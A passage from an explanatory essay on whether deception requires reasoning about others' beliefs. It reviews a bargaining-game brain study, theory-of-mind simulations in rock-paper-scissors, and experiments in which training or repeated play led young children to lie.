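Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game*. A later analysis of the game, *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, gives the rules. A buyer learns what an object is worth to him, from 1 to 10, and suggests a price. The seller sees only the suggestion and then sets the actual price. If that price is below the object's value, the sale goes through and the buyer keeps the difference. Otherwise neither player gets anything. The 76 buyers each played 60 rounds without feedback.

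Bhatt and colleagues found three types of buyer. Some suggested higher prices for more valuable objects, and others revealed little about the value. A third group, the strategists, suggested high prices for cheap objects and low prices for valuable ones.

Suppose a seller responds to a suggestion of 1 with a price of 2, and to a suggestion of 5 with a price of 7. The objects are worth 3 and 9:

| | Object worth 3 | Object worth 9 | Buyer's total gain |
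|---|---|---|---|
| Informative buyer | Suggests 1, pays 2, gains 1 | Suggests 5, pays 7, gains 2 | 3 |
| Strategist | Suggests 5, no sale | Suggests 1, pays 2, gains 7 | 7 |

Each buyer makes one high and one low suggestion, so the seller cannot tell the buyers apart. The strategist gives up a small gain on the cheap object to make his low suggestion for the valuable one look believable. By imitating a more honest kind of buyer, he directly deceives the seller about his own type.

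Without feedback, the strategists could not have learned during the game that this trick worked. But they might have learned a rule from earlier haggling and followed it, as the red soldier follows its trained habits after its belief model is gone. Brain scans showed that the strategists used some regions differently, including one that psychologists often associate with thinking about other minds. That fits with them thinking about the seller, but the same regions are active in other tasks, so the scans cannot show how they reasoned. Sutter's filmed teams are more direct evidence, because they explained why they expected the receivers to disbelieve the truth.

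### How many layers pay

If people do use nested beliefs to deceive, one reason may be that doing so helps them win. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested whether nested beliefs give this advantage by having simulated players compete repeatedly in four games, including rock-paper-scissors.

A player with zero-order theory of mind predicts an opponent's next move from past moves. Suppose Ann has mostly played paper. A zero-order Bob expects more paper and plays scissors. If Ann has first-order theory of mind, she looks at the game from Bob's side, predicts scissors and plays rock. A second-order Bob foresees this and plays paper, and a third-order Ann answers with scissors. The simulated players tracked how well each depth of reasoning had predicted the opponent's moves, and could switch to a shallower one.

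In all four games, first-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents who reasoned less deeply. Going on to the third order brought little more.

De Weerd and colleagues count orders of theory of mind from the first belief attributed to someone else, so their first-order player has a second-order belief and their second-order player has a third-order belief. The simulations therefore support going one layer of belief further than Aitchison and colleagues did.

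The zero-order player learns patterns, so the simulations compare the two rival explanations. The results show that modelling the opponent's view can beat learning from past moves when the opponent is learning too. They don't show that people model their opponents' views, and winning at rock-paper-scissors depends mostly on outguessing the opponent, whether or not the player plants a false belief.

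According to Oey and colleagues, earlier experiments on economic games suggest that people reason an average of about 1.5 steps deep. They estimated that players in their own marble game reasoned at least two steps deep, but could not establish an upper limit.

### Teaching honest children to lie

Adults are poor subjects for testing whether deception requires reasoning about beliefs, because they can nearly always do such reasoning. Three-year-olds are better subjects because many of them fail false-belief tests.

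Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, used a hide-and-seek game in which a child could win a prize by misleading an adult about its location. They selected 42 children who told the truth on all ten trials. They then taught one group about mental states, including false beliefs, and a control group about physical concepts.

The children who had learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month. The control children were significantly less inclined to lie. *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the group assignment as random, while the study describes the children as matched. Both can be true if the researchers matched the children in pairs and then randomly chose which child in each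 pair received which training.

Older or more talkative children may be better both at understanding minds and at lying. Random assignment should roughly even out such differences between the groups, so a later gap in lying is probably due to the training. But the training had several parts, and the study does not show which of them made the difference. The training may have taught the children to represent the adult's belief, or just made them notice that people act on what they hear.

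The study also cannot show that children need the training to lie. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that the control children also lied more and more over six days of testing, although they still lied less than the trained children.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 children aged nine and ten who had all admitted disliking a disappointing gift. Children who pretend to like such a gift are deceiving the giver about their own preferences, and therefore about their type. Over four weekly sessions, one group discussed stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, while the other discussed physical events. The first group was then more likely to tell the polite lie, even though Gao and colleagues had deliberately left a story about white lies out of the training.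 The effect had faded six months later. One teacher taught the first group and another taught the second, so a difference between the teachers could explain part of the result.

Other children have learned to deceive without any lessons about minds. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children just under three played a hiding game against an adult, with ten chances a day to win a treat. They showed little or no ability to deceive at first, but most deceived systematically by the tenth day. According to Quartz's report *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too*, the slowest group still lied only 41% of the time at the end, and the fastest learners had scored higher on theory of mind and on executive function, which includes self-control.

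This is what the rule-learning explanation predicts. The children played the same game repeatedly and saw each time whether they had won. They may have come to understand what the adult believed, or noticed that pointing to the wrong place produced a treat. The fast learners' higher scores suggest that understanding minds helps a child find the trick, but self-control could also help, since the child has to resist pointing to the treat.

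In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were just under four years old. The children's understanding of false beliefs did not predict how their lying developed, but their self-control did, as did their understanding that people want different things and that someone who has not seen a thing may not know about it. A child with this last ability can realise that an adult does not know where the treat is, even if the child cannot represent a false belief about it.

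Practice at lying may also improve children's understanding of minds. *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment in which researchers spent four days teaching one group of children to win a hiding game by deceiving an adult. These children then did better than a control group on tests of theory of mind and executive function.

Gao and colleagues report that two meta-analyses from 2021 found a small positive association between theory of mind and lying, based mostly on studies that measured both without changing either. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites studies of this kind for the claim that successful lies require theory of mind. These studies show only that better liars tend to do better on theory of mind tests, which would also be true if theory of mind helped people lie without being necessary, or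 if lying helped to develop theory of mind.

Some deception seems to start well before children pass tests of false belief. Nautilus' *Babies Learn the Art of Deception Before Their First Birthday* describes a survey of the parents of more than 750 children. The parents reported that about a quarter of the children were deceiving by ten months, and half by 17 months. Parents may read too much into a baby's behaviour, but if even some of these reports are right, the simplest forms of deception probably do not require a belief about a belief.

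It is also unclear what the hiding games measure. Klafka's dissertation on children's lying notes a continuing debate about whether the usual tasks test a child's ability to manipulate minds at all. Experimenters could check this by sometimes letting the adult see where the prize goes. A child who has only learned that pointing to the wrong cup wins would still point to it, while one who is thinking about the adult's belief should realise that the trick won't work. Only the first few such rounds would be informative, because the child could then learn the exception as another rule.
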